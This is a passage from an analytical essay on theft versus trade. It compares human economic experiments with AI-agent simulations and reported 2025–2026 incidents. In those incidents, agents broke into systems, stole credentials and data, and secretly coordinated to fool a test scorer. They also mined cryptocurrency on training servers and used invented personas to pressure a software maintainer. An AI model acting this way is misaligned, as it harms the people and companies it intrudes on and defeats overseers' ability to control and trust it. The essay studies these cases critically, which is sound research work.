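| Producers' time spent on defence | If this person robs | If this person produces |
|---|---|---|
| None | $54.00 | $6.00 |
| 50% | $7.40 | $3.00 |
| 70% | $2.26 | $1.80 |
| 80% | $0.93 | $1.20 |

The group would earn most if everyone produced and nobody spent time on defence, but then a single robber could earn nine times as much as a producer. The theory predicts that seven people will rob and the other three will spend 70 per cent of their time on defence. Each robber then earns 60 cents and each producer 41. Nobody gains by switching, because a robber who switched to producing would get 57 cents and a producer who switched to robbing would get 38.

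In three further groups, Duffy and Kim added an eleventh participant, "the agent", who acted as a government. At the start of each round, the agent announced what share of their time producers had to spend on defence, and could not change it afterwards. The agent earned the same as a producer. The theory predicts that the agent will choose 80 per cent and that nobody will rob. The next table shows averages for the last ten rounds.

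| Groups | Robbers predicted | Robbers observed | Defence predicted | Defence observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group without a government | 7 | 7.1 | 70% | 70% |
| Second group without a government | 7 | 8.5 | 70% | 29% |
| Third group without a government | 7 | 6.8 | 70% | 68% |
| Three groups with a government | 0 | 0.6 | 80% | 79% |

Without a government, people robbed slightly more than the theory predicts, mainly because of the second group. Its producers defended themselves so little that, under the payoff table, robbery was worthwhile for nine of the ten people. On average, slightly fewer than nine robbed, so the extra robbery came from weak defence rather than unusual greed. In two rounds all ten people chose to rob, so nobody produced anything to steal and everybody earned nothing.

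Before each round, participants also forecast how many others would rob and how much time producers would spend on defence. Judged by their own forecasts, those who robbed had nearly always made the more profitable choice, while those who produced had made it only 41, 12 and 49 per cent of the time in the three groups. Some producers may have misread the table, and others may have hoped that more people would join them in producing.

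In the last ten rounds, 17 of the 30 people in the groups without a government switched between Oppenheimer's two means, producing and robbing, from round to round. Another 11 always robbed, and 2 always produced.

#### What the government added

Producers without a government could also have made robbery unprofitable by spending 80 per cent of their time on defence, but they chose at the same time as the robbers. With seven people robbing, three producers would earn 41 cents each by spending 70 per cent of their time on defence and 40 cents by spending 80 per cent, so they had no reason to spend more than 70 per cent. The agent solved this commitment problem because it chose first and could not change its choice.

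All three agents found the 80 per cent rule within about ten rounds, but none stuck to it. The agents lowered defence to 70 per cent eight times in total. In interviews afterwards, they said they had hoped everyone would keep producing, so that they could gradually reduce defence and make the whole group richer. Instead, the small cut made robbing slightly more profitable than producing, and between four and eight people who had lived peacefully for several rounds turned to robbery at once.

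When everyone obeyed the 80 per cent rule, each participant earned $1.20 a round. That was about twice what they could expect without a government, but only a fifth of the $6.00 they could have earned if nobody had needed defence.

The agent in this experiment could not take anything for himself, unlike Olson's stationary bandit, so the experiment doesn't show how a ruler with that power would behave. The experimenters also provided each group's government. Bruner and Boyce (2013), in *Voluntary Contributions to Property Rights*, tested whether people would contribute to making property secure themselves. As their theory predicted, nobody contributed unless participants could commit themselves in advance.

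Bruner and Oxoby (2008), in *Can Foreign Aid Buy Investment*, had pairs of participants play a conflict game once and varied the strength of their property rights. When property rights were stronger, participants fought less and invested more.

### Property without police

Kimbrough, Smith and Wilson (2010), in *Exchange, Theft, and the Social Formation of Property*, let participants talk. Each had a virtual house, made goods and could gain by specialising and trading. They could also take each other's goods at no cost, and nobody enforced ownership. According to *property species*, a podcast about the experiments, the instructions did not mention stealing, so participants had to discover that they could do it.

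If everyone had cared only about immediate gain, they would have taken whatever they could, and nobody would have had much reason to produce goods for exchange. Some groups failed to establish any respect for property. In others, participants banded together in the chat room, explained the gains from trade and persuaded each other that everyone would be better off without theft. They also had to keep their word, since promises alone did not stop people from stealing.

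Kimbrough and colleagues also gave some participants private ways to protect their goods, which tended to make the results worse. One speaker in the podcast said that when participants could shun others, they closed themselves off, which stopped both theft and trade. A purely defensive measure can therefore reduce seizure without leading to exchange.

Letting people join forces did not reliably help either. In *Anarchy, Groups, and Conflict*, Smith, Skarbek and Wilson gave participants a good they could use to earn money, plunder others or guard against plunder. Participants who could pool their resources in groups cooperated no more than those who could not, and may have fought more. A group strong enough to guard its members is also better able to rob outsiders.

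#### Refashioning theft into trade

In *Learning to respect property by refashioning theft into trade*, Kimbrough (2010) again let participants take goods freely. In five of six sessions, participants invented a convention he called "mutual taking". For example, if one person has too many red goods and another has too many blue ones, each lets the other take some instead of sending them. Someone who saw only the goods move would count two thefts, but under the refusal test this is an exchange because both holders agreed.

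Kaplan, Schniter and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental Tests of the Tolerated Theft and Risk-Reduction Theories of Resource Exchange*, saw a similar change. Their participants had plenty at different times, so someone with a surplus could help a neighbour who was short and receive help later. They could give resources away, try to take them or resist others' attempts to take them, and resistance was costly for both sides. Many began by trying to take but shifted over time to giving to each other in turn, although nothing in the instructions suggested it.

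Another experiment by Kimbrough, Smith and Wilson, *Historical Property Rights, Sociality, and the Emergence of Impersonal Exchange*, placed participants in three virtual villages, where they needed a good available only from abroad. Those whose property had previously been unprotected found it harder to build the relationships needed for long-distance trade.

#### Elites and peasants

In most of these experiments, anyone could steal from anyone, so a thief could expect his victim to steal from him in return. Wilson's *Competition or Collusion* describes a more unequal setting, in which elites could fight each other and collect tribute from peasants. When the elites had access to fewer of the peasants, they fought each other far less but took markedly more tribute.

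The experiment gives some support to Thompson's "market for theft" between rival AIs, since the elites took more when they had less opportunity to compete for peasants. But people caught between rival AIs might also suffer from the fighting, which his model leaves out.

### How much people hold back

The simplest way to measure respect for property is to let one person take from another who can do nothing about it. Faillo, Rizzolli and Tontrup did this anonymously in *Thou shalt not steal* (2019), so takers had no reason to fear punishment or a bad reputation. Participants showed little respect for property, but they took significantly less than the maximum, which a purely selfish person would have taken. They took less when the owner had earned the property by completing a task, as Locke's theory of property would suggest.

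The gap between predicted and actual theft depends on the setting. In the silent, neutrally worded games, people stole about as much as selfish players would, or slightly more. They stole less than selfish players would when they could talk and arrange exchanges, or when they knew that someone had worked for the goods. But these experiments also differed in many other ways, so comparing them cannot show how much of the gap came from talk and how much from moral feeling.

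Participants also bring habits of restraint from the society they live in. Fabbri and colleagues (2024) ran a game in Benin in which people could take from others, after a land reform in randomly chosen communities. The reform reduced taking, mainly among people whose land it covered and who could more easily use the courts. The reform did not change the game, so these people seem to have brought to it an attitude they had learned elsewhere.

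The stakes were small, so it is hard to tell how strong these habits are. Duffy and Kim's participants earned about $29 to $35 on average for a 75-minute session. At the predicted outcome without a government, a robber who switched to producing would have given up three cents a round. Someone who refuses to rob for that amount might still do so for a much larger one.

Participants may steal more readily in a laboratory than elsewhere, because their victims won't go hungry and they won't go to prison. Chapman University's *Steal or trade* (2010) describes a demonstration of the virtual-house experiment at which students laughed as they took each other's goods. Some probably saw it as a game in which stealing was a clever move.

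### What carries over to an agent without norms

The silent games are probably the better guide to how an acquisitive AI with no objection to theft would behave. Duffy and Kim's students presumably disapproved of robbery in ordinary life, but in a game that never used the word, most of them robbed when it was profitable. Their responses to defence therefore did not depend much on moral feeling. An AI that understood the payoff table at least as well as they did should respond in the same direction, and might notice a drop in defence sooner.

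The experiments with talk are harder to apply, because people had to trust each other before they could trade. Kimbrough also tested simple software agents in his economy. They returned favours and repeated whatever raised their earnings, and he had tuned them to match how people behaved when property was secure. When theft was possible, their behaviour did not match people's, because they did not invent mutual taking as the people had. Once he made that convention available to the agents, they adopted it and matched the human results again.

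These agents had no concept of theft as wrong, so an agent can follow a property convention without morally objecting to breaking it. But Kimbrough had programmed them to return favours. An AI without that tendency would need a selfish reason to follow the convention, such as expecting to gain more from future exchanges than from one theft.

The participants always had such a reason when they met repeatedly, because nobody could remove another participant from the game and take over that person's means of production. An AI that could replace the people it robbed would not have that reason.

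## Simulations in which AI agents can gather, trade or rob

The software agents in Kimbrough's experiment followed simple rules that he had tuned to match people's behaviour. In other simulations, AI agents work out for themselves whether to gather, trade or rob.

Some of these agents learn inside the simulation through reinforcement learning, starting with random moves and gradually repeating whatever brings them reward. They have not learned from people or their writing, so they have no idea that stealing is wrong. Other agents are language models, like those behind ChatGPT, which learned from vast amounts of human writing before the simulation began. The researcher describes the rules in words, and the model replies with its next move.

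If an agent trained by reward starts attacking its neighbours, attacking probably increased its reward during training. A language model might attack for the same reason, or because people's stories about starving strangers often end in an attack.

### Agents that learned to attack

In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017), Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues at the AI laboratory DeepMind trained pairs of agents to play a game called Gathering. The agents move around a grid and pick apples, each worth one point. A new apple grows in the same place after a delay. Each agent can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other agent from the game for a set time. A hit earns no points, so the only reason to fire is to collect apples without competition.

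Leibo's team changed how fast the apples grew back and how long a hit kept the rival away. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired more often where apples were scarce or where a hit removed the rival for longer.

An invented example shows why. Suppose one apple appears every 5 steps and two agents share them equally. Hitting the rival takes 10 steps, during which the attacker picks nothing and so loses 1 apple. If the rival then disappears for 25 steps, the attacker picks 5 apples instead of 2.5, for a net gain of 1.5. If the rival disappears for only 5 steps, the attacker gains half an apple, which is less than the 1 apple lost during the attack. And if there are more apples than two agents can pick, the attacker gains nothing from the rival's absence. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), which uses the same game to test strategies written by language models, notes that fighting also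 wastes time and lowers the total harvest.

More patient agents, those with a higher discount factor, attacked more readily. An attack took time immediately and its benefit came later, as in Garfinkel and Skaperdas's two-period model. Unlike Olson's stationary bandit, an agent in Gathering needs nothing from its victim.

Agents with larger neural networks attacked more too. Leibo and colleagues explained that hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples, so it takes a larger network. In their second game, where two wolves could earn more by hunting together, cooperation was the harder skill, and agents with larger networks cooperated more.

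The agents could not trade, and nobody owned the apples, so an agent that drove off its rival was closer to a settler fencing off a common than to a thief. But these agents had no moral training, which might also be true of an acquisitive AI, and they responded to the return on using force much as the economic models predict.

### Robbery before and after a ruler

*Artificial Leviathan* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation that gave language models a wider choice. Nine agents, all using OpenAI's GPT-3.5, each started with 10 units of land and 2 units of food, and ate 1 unit of food a day. Once a day, each could farm, offer a trade, give something away or try to rob another agent. The victim could fight back or submit. An agent that submitted became the robber's permanent subordinate, and could expect the robber to protect it from other agents in return.

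The title refers to the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who argued that people would accept an absolute ruler to escape a war of all against all. The simulated agents did much the same. Submission spread until every agent answered to a single ruler, directly or through a chain of superiors. The table shows the average mix of actions before and after that point, across 85 runs.

| Share of all actions | Before one ruler | After one ruler |
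|---|---|---|
| Attempts to rob | 39.1% | 3.7% |
| Robberies that the victim resisted | 31.2% | 1.0% |
| Farming | 47.7% | 73.7% |
| Offers to trade | 13.2% | 22.8% |
| Trades that the other side accepted | 4.4% | 6.8% |

Robbery also nearly vanished in Duffy and Kim's experiment once a group had a government. But Dai and colleagues had given their agents strong hints. In the instructions, they described the agents as self-centred, freed them from ethical considerations and stated that an agent with less than one unit of food would rob next. They also promised higher social position for successful robbery, but not for farming.

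Hunger doesn't explain the early robberies. A day of farming produced a random amount of food, from zero up to the number of units of land the agent held, so an agent with 10 units could expect an average of 5 units of food a day, five times what it ate.

Changing the agents' traits, including how much they differed in strength, mostly had little effect. Differences in strength may have mattered little because, under the rules, an agent with an advantage of 0.4, a wider gap than most pairs had, still won only 60 per cent of its fights. Experience mattered more. A robber whose victim submitted tended to rob again sooner than one whose victim fought back, and agents with longer memories accepted a ruler earlier.

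The ruler may have kept robbing its subjects even though robbery fell overall. A subordinate could not refuse its superior, so the ruler could take food at will, like a stationary bandit. In a group of nine, the ruler takes one action in nine, so if it had committed all the remaining robberies, it would have robbed somebody about every third day. Trade offers became more common, but the other side still refused about two-thirds of them.

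*MASS* (2026), which presents a system for testing social theories with simulated agents, describes a similar change. Its agents put about 23 per cent of their resources into conflict under anarchy and less than 10 per cent once they had a government. Leaders first appeared when a conflict parameter, m, reached 0.86, and became stable above 0.97. If m measures the decisiveness of fighting, as in the contest function, the result is close to Hirshleifer's, in which anarchy breaks down when decisiveness exceeds one. But the agents fought less under anarchy than the theory being tested predicted, which was that 30 to 45 per cent of resources would go to conflict.

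A language model trained on text about Hobbes may also reproduce his story without reasoning as people would. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) cites a comparison of language models with twenty datasets of human behaviour, in which even the strongest models matched people only modestly.

### When there is not enough to go round

Masumori and Ikegami's *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) describes a much harsher test, in which two language-model agents stood side by side in a world without food, each with 20 units of energy. Standing still used one unit per step, so each had about 20 steps to live. An agent could share its energy, or kill the other and take what it had. An attacker would roughly double its remaining time but would still starve.

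The table shows the percentage of trials in which agents attacked or shared. In the "game" columns, the instructions contained one extra sentence telling the model that it was a player in a simulation game.

| Model | Attacked | Attacked ("game") | Shared | Shared ("game") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83 | 17 | 0 | 17 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17 |
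| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 0 | 17 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 0 | 83 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every rate is a multiple of one-sixth, which suggests six trials per setting. GPT-4o's 83 per cent would then be five of the six trials.

Five of the eight models never attacked, although the rules did not penalize attacking. GPT-4.1 never shared either, so it may not have held back out of generosity. In many trials, the two agents looked for food together until both died. Masumori and Ikegami conclude that larger models are more aggressive, but two of the models they class as larger, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, never attacked.

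In a longer simulation with food and up to 60 agents, GPT-4o shared often and attacked only occasionally. This is consistent with scarcity causing the violence in the two-agent test. But agents in the longer simulation could also reproduce, and each had many neighbours instead of one.

*The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (Pasichnyk, 2026) isolated the effect of scarcity better. Sixteen agents, all running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, could gather food, trade or attack. The runs in the table differed only in how much food each agent used per turn.

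| Food used per turn | Trades | Attacks | Survivors | Length in turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (two runs) | 11 and 12 | 76 and 85 | 3 and 4 | 60 |
| 4 | 12 | 63 | 2 | 60 |
| 5 | 29 | 61 | 2 | 60 |
| 6 | 16 | 39 | 1 | 58 |
| 7 | 8 | 19 | 1 | 20 |

Trade peaked at medium scarcity, which Pasichnyk compares to a finding in psychology that moderate stress produces the best performance. The number of attacks fell as food became scarcer, the opposite of the result in Gathering, but mostly because the agents died sooner. They took 648 actions at the lowest scarcity and only 201 at the highest. As a share of actions, attacks fell only from 12 or 13 per cent to 9 per cent, while completed trades rose from about 2 per cent to 4 per cent. Most levels were run only once, so these differences could be due to chance.

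In another run, food was easy to get, the agents competed to reproduce instead, and none of them attacked. Pasichnyk attributes this to the different kind of competition, but the agents in that run could also message each other and lived on a smaller grid.

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) places five language-model agents in a shared fishery whose stock collapses if they take too much. They can govern themselves by penalising large catches, moving resources between members or expelling a member. Self-government raised the chance of all five surviving by 22.5 percentage points when the fishery could support them all, but this advantage disappeared when it could not.

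The agents' willingness to sacrifice another member, or themselves, depended on how scarce resources were. When they had savings from earlier, they were much less willing to expel anyone. Expulsion is seizure under the refusal test, because the expelled member loses access to the fishery and cannot refuse. The group organises this seizure, as Oppenheimer thought states did. The agents voiced ethical concern throughout, even when they sacrificed each other, so their moral language was a poor predictor of their actions.

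### What the prompt contributes

People in the virtual-house experiments had to discover that they could steal, whereas language models are usually given a list of options that includes it. Masumori and Ikegami told their agents that they could "attack and kill" others to get their energy. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) describes a game that a player can win by eliminating everybody else. A model trained on thousands of game manuals may treat a listed attack as a move it is supposed to use.

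In preliminary tests, Masumori and Ikegami got similar results when they replaced "attack and kill" with the softer "attack and eliminate" or just "attack". But GPT-4o attacked far less often when the instructions called the situation a game. The researchers take this as a sign that its earlier attacks came from a genuine survival instinct and were not just strategic play.

The evidence for that is weak. With six trials in each setting, a difference as large as GPT-4o's would arise by chance about 8 per cent of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half of its trials in both settings. The extra sentence may also have led GPT-4o to draw on a different kind of text, in which players show good sportsmanship. In people, seeing an experiment as a game may have the opposite effect.

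One sentence of framing also changed how readily the agents in the fishery sacrificed each other. An attack rate measured under one set of instructions may therefore not hold for the same model under another.

### Five towns with the same rules

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) compared models under the same instructions by running five copies of a simulated town for 15 days. Four towns each used a single model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5-mini), and the fifth used a mixture. The agents could file complaints at a police station and, with a 70 per cent vote at the town hall, change the rules or punish a member. According to IFLScience, they could earn energy by harmless means such as exploring and socialising, but they also had tools for theft and arson.

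The towns turned out very differently. Gizmodo reported that all ten agents in the Claude town survived, with no crimes recorded. In the Gemini town, agents had committed 683 crimes by the end and the number was still rising, according to *EMERGENCE WORLD*, by the simulation's developer, Emergence AI. Agents in the Grok town committed about 180 crimes and all died within four days, Angelo (2026) wrote in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*.

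Many of these crimes were not thefts. A blog post on alphai.cz (2026) divides the Grok town's 183 crimes into dozens of thefts, more than a hundred assaults and six cases of arson, which means fewer than 77 were thefts.

All five towns began with the same roles and rules, so different starting conditions cannot explain the gap between them. Luck might explain some of it. Emergence AI ran each version several times and found that runs of the same version developed in broadly similar ways, but its published figures come from one representative run.

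Newer models were not consistently more peaceful. GPT-4.1 never attacked in the test where the older GPT-4o usually did, but Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash, which are newer than both, produced violent towns.

Akkil and colleagues found that the same models behaved differently in the mixed town than among copies of themselves. A developer who tests a model only among its own copies could therefore miss how it will behave around agents that steal.

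### Agents that only have to make money

In business simulations, the models pursue profit and often have no action labelled robbery. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) reviews experiments, many with only two competitors, in which language models began to collude or divide the market between them without being told to. Their sales, like a monopolist's, pass the refusal test but look more like taking under the weakness test. In one of the studies, only strict enforcement curbed the collusion.

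AI agents may not supply that enforcement themselves. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* summarises an experiment in which agents could pay to punish members who did not contribute to a common fund. Models designed for step-by-step reasoning more often declined to pay for punishment and lived off others' contributions, which left them and the group worse off. People in Bruner and Boyce's experiment were similarly reluctant to pay for secure property.

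Models can also take too much by mistake. In an earlier version of the fishery simulation, only a small fraction of models kept the shared resource going, and most failures came from poor reasoning about long-term consequences. When a model ruins its own future income by accident, we learn little about what a more capable system would choose.

*Vending-Bench* (2025), which gives a model a simulated vending machine business to run, records a different kind of mistake. In Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run, the model could not stock its machine, decided to close the business and announced the closure. When fees continued, it sent an urgent email complaining that they were unauthorised. The model took nothing from anyone, but it wrongly believed that somebody was taking money it was entitled to keep. A more capable system with the same false belief might seize the money back and regard this as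 recovering its own property.

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) objects that experiments on strategic behaviour typically use stylised games that lack the feedback and enforcement of real markets. In Masumori and Ikegami's two-agent test, for example, nobody could punish a killer afterwards, so the results cannot show whether GPT-4o would have held back if killing could be punished. A more useful test would give a model a task like the theorem-prover's and let it either rent machines or break into them. Researchers could then vary only the chance of getting caught to find the point at which the model switches between renting and breaking in.

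## What AI agents have taken without permission so far

Outside simulations, AI agents have taken computing power, passwords and private data that belonged to somebody else. Most of the cases that developers and evaluators have documented in detail arose in cybersecurity tests, where the agents were told to break into a practice target. The idea of breaking in therefore came from their instructions, but the agents broke into systems they had no permission to enter.

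### Mining cryptocurrency on the developers' machines

The closest real match to the theorem-proving AI is ROME, an agent whose developers trained it on Alibaba's cloud servers to write and run software. Their paper, *Let It Flow* (2025), reports that Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from those servers early one morning. The developers first suspected an outside intruder or a misconfigured network. When they compared the alert times with their own logs, they found that ROME had started the programs responsible.

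The AI agent ROME used some of the processors meant for its training to mine cryptocurrency, doing calculations that a digital currency's network rewards with new coins. It also opened an unauthorised connection to an outside machine. Neither action was requested or needed for any of its tasks. The mining cost ROME nothing, but it raised the developers' bills and reduced their training capacity. The developers later wrote training examples to discourage such behaviour.

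Mining looks like an attempt to get money, which is useful for almost any goal, and under present law ROME could not have earned money of its own through honest work. But the developers report no amounts and do not explain who would have received the coins. They call the mining an "instrumental side effect" of training, but an action is instrumental only if it serves some further aim, and they identify none. Reinforcement learning encourages agents to experiment, and ROME may simply have tried something it knew about from internet text. The violations recurred over several runs, so they were not a single accident, but the developers do not report how many involved mining.

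### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of test tasks in which an agent must use one particular flaw to break into a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. Its makers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs can't be broken into through the intended flaw, so an agent given one of these had no permitted way to pass.

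Three outside researchers, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, then spent six days at OpenAI studying what had happened. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had found a way to leave each other messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. They took login details, private datasets and database records, and took over a cloud computer that another firm's customer was renting, which they used as a base.

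On 10 July, some agents requested access to private datasets before taking data without permission. At least one request came from a stolen account, and a few requests succeeded. Other agents got no answer or wanted data that nobody could request. The next morning, one agent found a way in that didn't require permission, and hundreds of others stopped what they were doing to join it.

Fortune (2026) reported soon afterwards that the agents had been looking for answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to know how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags. But they believed the scorer would read the record of their work and fail any agent that had got its flag in a forbidden way, and they attacked Hugging Face largely to get round this check.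 OpenAI was not using any such check, so the agents could have cheated successfully by handing in the flags.

The investigators had an AI model sort the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, 89 as seeking solutions or records of earlier attempts, 66 as seeking infrastructure or login details more generally, and 21 as seeking to help other agents. Most had several reasons. The investigators did not have time to check the sorting in detail.

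#### What the agents had to lose

OpenAI paid for the agents' computing time, so an agent mainly stood to lose its chance of passing. One agent had prepared an experiment that would interfere with the scoring. It thought the experiment might have less than a 5 per cent chance of helping and more than a 20 per cent chance of spoiling the agent's own result, so it removed the experiment minutes before finishing. Like the theorem-prover that rents because it might lose too much by breaking in, this agent held back without any moral objection.

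Other agents had seen a flag that came from a forbidden method and expected the scorer to fail them whatever they did next. Their fellow agents pressed them to volunteer for experiments that would probably end their runs, and several agreed. One of them reasoned: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Similarly, in Saklakov's model, an AI that expects shutdown however well it behaves loses little by fighting. Believing the scorer was strict made the agents work harder at cheating, because honest work would also have failed on an impossible task.

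The records of the agents' reasoning suggest that they thought of what they were doing as cheating, although Fortune raised the possibility that they did not. Many noted that the attack was outside the task, and one continued because "task impossible, peers doing it". A few held back. One refused to take part, and another proposed emailing a researcher for access to data but dropped the plan when a fellow agent vetoed it. Such scruples rarely changed what the agents did. In a search of about 1,300 records, the investigators found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

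OpenAI could have stopped the agents earlier. It later traced related activity back to May, and according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), it had missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. Early on 12 July, many of the agents, including all the main organisers of the attack, stopped running, and the investigators could not establish why. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day.

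### Real companies mistaken for practice targets

The attack prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake had left the connection open.

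In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its practice target and attacked a real company of the same name instead. It took login details and got into a database holding several hundred rows of the company's data. In every run it eventually recognised that the company was real but carried on.

In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, whose login details the model took and then used. To publish the package, Mythos 5 had needed an account, which required an email address, which in turn required a phone number. It tried several ways to get money for a phone number, but all of them failed. It then found a free email service that did not require one and stopped looking for money. An agent that also wanted money for later use would have had a reason to keep looking.

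In the last run, an internal test model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's system. It later concluded that the company was real and stopped on its own. The registry's security system removed Mythos 5's package after about an hour. Otherwise nobody outside seems to have stopped the models, and the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed them.

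Anthropic found "no evidence" of a model "pursuing a goal of its own" and attributed the incidents mainly to the faulty set-up. A model that believes a company is fictional does not think it is taking anything from anybody, so it is mistaken about the baseline of entitlements rather than knowingly ignoring it. This explanation works less well for Opus 4.7. In two of its four runs, it concluded that the real company must be part of the exercise, which would have been convenient for a model trying to finish. Anthropic also has an interest in the milder interpretation, though it was arranging an outside review by METR, the evaluation organisation where Wijk and Cotra work.

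### Pressure on a software maintainer

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models, gave its agents internet access so they could download tools for a hacking exercise on a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counted 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs.

In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused, so the agent got nothing. If the maintainer had agreed, the case would have resembled the manipulation on Omohundro's list, because the agent would have obtained consent by deception. One agent also publicly offered to work with others on the same exercise, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left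 behind.

AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and ended all the runs within an hour. On 4 August, the day AISI announced its findings, a second tester reported further cases, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

AISI thinks the agents overstepped because they were persistent and the exercise was hard. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it could not succeed within the permitted scope. But some agents overstepped even when they had what they needed to solve the exercise as intended.

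### What digital theft costs

None of these agents paid for its own computing, so the incidents do not show whether theft would have been worth the expense. A study by Anthropic gives a rough idea. It tested AI models on smart contracts, programs that hold and move cryptocurrency automatically. The researchers told the models to look for flaws and had them work on copies, so nobody lost any money. The models successfully attacked 207 of 405 contracts that real thieves had already robbed, taking $550.1 million in simulated funds.

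Finding previously unknown flaws was much less profitable. The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows leading AI models racking up millions* describes a separate test on 2,849 new contracts, in which GPT-5 took $3,694 at a computing cost of about $3,476, or about $1.22 per contract. All the money came from two flaws, with an average profit of $109 each after computing costs.

A one in ten chance of being caught after each theft, with a penalty of more than $1,090, would have turned that profit into a loss. Honest work would also have been more profitable than stealing if the same computing time could earn more than 6 per cent above its cost.

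The profit was thin, so it depended heavily on the price of computing. At half the cost, GPT-5 would have made $1,956 instead of $218 from the same two thefts. More capable models might also find more flaws. Anthropic reported in 2026 that its Mythos Preview model did better than every other model it tested on an updated version of the benchmark. And if somebody else paid for an agent's computing, as happened with the agents that attacked Hugging Face, the whole $3,694 would be profit for the agent.

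### How many agents stayed within bounds

By the time of the Hugging Face attack, METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Nobody knows how many times agents could have done these things but did not, so the table shows shares only for individual tests where they can be calculated.

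| Test | Runs or agents | Went out of bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's review | 141,006 runs | 6 runs (0.004%) |
| AISI, Mythos 5 | 43 runs | 9 runs (21%) |
| AISI, GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 runs | 1 run (3%) |
| AISI, five other models | 44 runs | None |
| OpenAI agents on the message board before the attack | 533 agents | Over 90% |

The shares differ so much partly because the tests gave agents different opportunities. Most of Anthropic's runs may never have encountered a real company's systems, and if so, they are weak evidence of what the models would have done there. The 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face were a small fraction of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched, but most of the others never used the message board. Nearly all the agents that were already using it when the attack began joined the attack.

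The higher figures have the opposite weakness. The 533 agents read each other's messages and nearly all ran on the same model, so their decisions were not independent. Most of the 19 actions AISI reported came from one agent's sustained effort. The testers had also switched off safeguards that the public versions of these models have, and AISI found no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. A forecaster would need to know how often agents in ordinary use notice something they could take, and how often they then leave it alone.

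### A goal of their own, or only a task

The Hugging Face agents behaved in some ways like Omohundro's chess robot. Two-thirds of the agents in the sample sought infrastructure or login details in general, and agents often had no definite plan for using what they might find. They also gave up their own chances in order to help each other, which a selfish agent would not do. But most were copies of a single model, and under Gans's argument, exact copies may share the same interests. OpenAI had also trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain why they helped each other even if they had no common purpose.

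Many commentators prefer the simpler explanation that the agents were trying to finish a task and ignored the limits on how they could do it. The security writer Bruce Schneier calls this "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), which suggests a genie granting a wish by means the wisher would have forbidden. OpenAI first described its models as acting only "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem", and a Hugging Face employee who studied the attack told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

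If this is right, an agent should stop taking things once it has what the task requires, as Mythos 5 did when it found free email. Agents should also take less when the task has a permitted solution and clear limits. The evidence on this is mixed. The agents that began looking for ways to cheat in ExploitGym usually had impossible tasks, but they did so even though the instructions clearly stated which flaw they were allowed to use. Some of AISI's agents also overstepped when they could have succeeded honestly.

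It is also unclear what the task was. OpenAI wanted to measure what its agents could do, while the agents were trying to get a passing score, even on tasks they knew to be impossible. OpenAI later described their actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". The agents may have acquired the aim of scoring well during training, which rewards high scores, though Wijk and colleagues did not investigate where it came from. If so, the agents had a goal of their own and sought resources to serve it, which would make them acquisitive in a narrow sense, for as long as the test lasted.

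ROME's mining does not fit this account, because it did not improve ROME's score. For the other agents, the account implies that how much they take depends on the task. An agent trying to pass a test has little use for stolen passwords once the test is over, but one told to make as much money as possible over a year would have a use for them all year.

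## Where the comparison between human takers and AI breaks down

Most of the evidence on when takers turn to force comes from people, who have to eat, grow old and share the loot with their companions. An AI system may not have to do any of these things. These differences change conditions that mattered in the human cases, such as what the taker could gain and how much he needed his victims. Some of the differences make seizure more likely, and others make it less likely.

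### Needs and satisfaction

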